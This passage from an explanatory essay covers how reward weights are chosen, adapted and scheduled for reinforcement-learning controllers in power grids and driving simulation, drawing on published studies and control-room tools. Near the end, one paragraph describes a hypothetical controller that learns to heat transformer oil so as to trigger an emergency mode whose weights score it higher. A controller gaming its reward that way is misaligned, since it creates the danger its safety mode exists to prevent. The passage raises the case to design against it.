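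Training a separate policy for each mode can cause problems when the mode changes. A normal-mode policy might heat the transformer's oil all morning because the heat-wave weights don't apply until noon, and the oil then takes hours to cool. A single policy that observes the current mode, and whose training includes mode changes, can learn to prepare for them.

### Weights adjusted during training

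A Lagrange multiplier is one kind of weight that an algorithm adjusts. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried another kind on a simulated car turning right across a pedestrian's path. Their model is meant to generate realistic near-misses for testing driving software, not to control a real vehicle.

The model moves both the car and the pedestrian. It learned first from 336 real encounters, then practised in the CARLA simulator, taking over whenever the two were less than five seconds from colliding. The reward gives −200 for a collision and 100 for reaching the goal, and a third term favours realistic speeds. After each training episode, the algorithm updates the weight on each term and rescales the weights to add up to 1:

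new weight ∝ old weight × exp(λ × size of the term's average score)

Here λ sets how fast the weights change. Pu and colleagues compared this rule with seven fixed settings. The ratio in the third column is calculated from their weights.

| Setting | Weights (collision, goal, speed) | Collision weight ÷ goal weight | Collision rate | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plus speed | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 4.5 | 11.2% | 73.1% |
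| Safety dominant | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 3 | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| Safety plus goal | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 1 | 13.8% | 76.4% |
| Speed dominant | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 1 | 15.3% | 72.8% |
| Equal | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 18.4% | 71.2% |
| Goal dominant | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.33 | 21.7% | 78.6% |
| Goal plus speed | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.22 | 23.5% | 77.9% |
| Adaptive | changing | changing | 8.3% | 81.2% |

Among the seven fixed settings, those with higher ratios had fewer collisions. The adaptive weights did better than all seven on both measures and produced paths closer to those of real people and cars.

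The better results on every measure suggest that the adaptive weights improved the learning rather than the trade-off. A policy that maximised one of the fixed sums would be on the Pareto front, so the fixed-weight policies probably did not maximise their own sums. The weights have no effect on the model once training ends, so the result is little evidence about changing weights while a controller runs.

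Why the rule reduced collisions is also unclear, because it strengthens whichever term has the largest average score. At the final rates, collisions contribute 0.083 × 200 = 16.6 points per episode and goals contribute 0.812 × 100 = 81.2. If episodes are equally long, the rule moves weight from collisions to goals, and in the fixed settings that shift was associated with more collisions. Pu and colleagues don't list the adapted weights with these results, and they report only one figure per setting, without the spread between training runs. They also didn't test any fixed ratio above 4.5.

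In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a more mixed benefit in language models trained on mathematics problems. The reward covered accuracy, brevity and clarity. One of their methods keeps the human-chosen weights but multiplies the whole reward by a factor that grows when the latest version of the model improves on the best trade-offs so far. It gave better averages than fixed weights on all three scores in four of nine comparisons.

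### How to choose a set of policies to train

Lautenbacher and colleagues took the third approach with their grid controllers, whose rewards cover line loading, deviation from the default layout and switching frequency. They used an algorithm called optimistic linear support to decide which weights to train on. It is easiest to follow with two objectives. Take the three policies from the earlier two-state example, A (4 and 8.5), B (6.5 and 8) and C (12.5 and 2), and suppose the designers haven't found them yet:

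1. Training with all the weight on one objective, and then all on the other, finds A and C.
2. A and C tie at a total of 6.55 when objective 1 has a weight of 0.43. The algorithm trains at this corner weight, where the best known policy changes, and finds B, which totals 7.35.
3. There are now two corners, at 0.17 (where A and B tie) and 0.5 (where B and C tie). The best possible total can't lie above a straight line between the totals at weights already tested. This leaves room for an improvement of about 0.3 at the first corner and 0.7 at the second, so the algorithm tries 0.5 first.
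4. Neither corner produces anything better, and the search ends after five training runs.

In practice, a training run can miss the best policy, which makes the last step less certain. Lautenbacher and colleagues stopped after a preset number of runs. Like any search over weights, the method also can't find policies in non-convex parts of the Pareto front.

The algorithm halved a standard measure of the gaps between neighbouring policies, compared with random weights. Operators can use the resulting set of policies to see how pursuing one aim worsens another. For example, switching less often can leave substations away from their default layout for longer.

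Lautenbacher and colleagues then disconnected lines at random and measured how much of a simulated week each controller kept the grid running:

| Line disconnections | Policy with three rewards | Policy with line loading only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Up to two a day | 97.7% | 58.6% |
| Up to four a day | 90.3% | 66.5% |

The policies with three rewards lasted longer in every row, but the figures are noisy. Those policies did better with two disconnections a day than with none, and the other policies did better with four than with two, which makes little sense. The researchers set aside only two simulated weeks for testing. The experiment also didn't test whether a person would choose well from the set, or whether changing policies partway through a week would help.

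### From five substations to a national grid

The test grid had five substations. A newer benchmark, used in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026), has 118 connection points and 186 lines. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2025) uses data from TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, for a network of 1,659 substations. It argues that existing methods for training sets of policies can't handle grids of this size.

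One alternative is to train a single policy with fixed weights and generate the operator's options afterwards. A planning program takes the layouts that the policy suggests for each hour. For each possible number of layout changes in a day, it looks for the plan with the lowest peak loading, assuming that any one line might fail. An operator can then compare the plan with one change directly with the plan with three, without interpreting a weight.

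The program takes four to seven minutes to plan a day. It found at least one plan without overloads on each of the 31 test days from the same period as the training data, but on only a little over 75% of 181 later days. On the remaining days, operators could not have avoided an overload by choosing a different plan from the list.

### What control rooms use

TenneT's operators already have a tool of this general kind. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) explains that it draws many sets of weights at random and computes the best plans for the next day under each set. It then narrows these down to about 20 to 30 that differ in which substations they switch. The operators see the line loadings and switching actions for each plan, and can consider information the software didn't have. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi,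 Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool with all eight of its users, who are senior operators. They completed every task, some with help, and their trust in the tool averaged 69 out of 100. Three of them rated the workload, all at the minimum, but two of those three were included because they had done especially well on the tasks. The test didn't include poor advice from the tool or a stressful situation, so it shows that operators can use the tool but not that they would reject a bad plan in an emergency.

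Other grid operators are at a similar stage. NESO, which runs Britain's electricity system, found partly developed tools for changing grid layouts in operation at 13 transmission companies. NESO reports that in most cases a support team runs the simulations and advises the operators. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* likewise describes the first AI tools in control rooms as assistants.

Swissgrid (2026) has gone further towards automation with a tool that deploys control energy, the reserve power that balances supply and demand. Its control-room staff were sceptical of the first prototype. There seems to be no published field trial of a grid controller changing its own weights during live operation.

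### Recognising the condition in time

A schedule helps only if the controller switches modes when it should, and when dangerous conditions are rare, false alarms can cost more than the detector saves. Suppose one hour in 100,000 is dangerous and carries a 2% risk of a £20 million fire. A detector catches 95% of dangerous hours and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary ones. Over 100,000 hours, it prevents an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.02 × £20 million = £380,000. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms, which total £2 million if each adds £2,000 in running costs. The detector saves money overall only if its false-alarm rate is below about 0.19%.

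This objection has a good answer for heat waves, because forecasts give days of warning and temperature readings rarely cause a mild day to be classified as hot. The objection is harder to answer for unforeseen conditions, because the schedule has no entry for them. The designers can add a default for readings outside every defined mode, such as handing the decision to a person. The 2016 PRISM design does something similar by reducing the controller's authority as conditions worsen.

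### Switching back and forth

Changing the weights changes how the controller responds to disturbances, and two settings that are each stable can be unstable in alternation. Take a plant with two deviations from target, x and y, and two settings:

- Under setting 1, the next x is twice the current y, and the next y is 0.
- Under setting 2, the next x is 0, and the next y is twice the current x.

Either setting alone removes any deviation within two steps. But if the controller alternates between them, starting with setting 2 at x = 1 and y = 0, the deviation grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on.

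The controller can easily start switching rapidly between modes when its own actions affect which mode it is in. Suppose emergency mode begins when the oil reaches 95 °C. The controller reduces the load, the oil cools to 94 °C, normal mode returns, and the load goes back up.

Two common remedies are separate thresholds for entering and leaving a mode, such as 95 °C and 85 °C, and a minimum time in each mode. In the example with x and y, staying in each setting for at least two steps is enough. A real plant needs its own analysis, and the minimum time may delay the response to an emergency. Engineers can check every possible switch in advance if there is a short list of approved settings, but this is much harder if an algorithm can produce any set of weights.

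### Rules that adjust the weights badly

The rule for changing the weights can be a poor proxy for what the designers want. Suppose the designers applied Pu and colleagues' rule to the transformer and scored safety as a deduction for fires. The safety term would then be zero on every day without a fire. With daily updates, λ = 0.01 and an average efficiency score of 0.75, one year without a fire would reduce the safety weight, relative to the efficiency weight, to about a fifteenth of its starting value, leaving less protection in the next heat wave.

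Lu, Wang and colleagues found that their rule needed careful calibration. With equal starting weights, it produced larger boosts to the reward, and they think this made the updates too aggressive. Their second method is for cases where nobody has stated a preference. It moves weight towards the objectives whose learning most improves overall performance, so the weights no longer reflect anyone's priorities.

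A controller can also exploit a schedule of weights. Suppose the weights on reliability, efficiency and safety are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in normal mode and 0.1, 0 and 0.9 in an emergency. An hour with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 1 has a weighted total of 0.83 in normal mode and 0.99 in an emergency. If hot oil triggers the emergency mode, training will favour a policy that heats the oil to trigger it. Designers can prevent this with a trigger that the controller can't influence, such as the outdoor temperature. If an algorithm adjusts the weights, they can set a minimum safety weight, but they have to choose it by hand.

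### Tracing responsibility

After an accident, investigators need to know which weights were in force and who approved them. With a fixed schedule, they can find both in the approved document and a log of the modes. With a set of plans, the operator's choice is on record, although an operator who picks from 30 plans still depends on the people who decided which 30 to show. With an adaptive algorithm, the weights depend on everything it has processed, so investigators would also need its full history. The engineers approved the rule for setting the weights, possibly without anyone seeing the weights it produced on the day of the accident.

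Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose monitoring the AI continuously and having a regulatory officer check whether the final decision complies with standards. Such a check is practical for TenneT's day-ahead plans, where operators can wait about an hour for the software. A controller that acts every few seconds leaves no time for it, so someone has to approve the weights, or the limits on how far they may change, before the controller starts.
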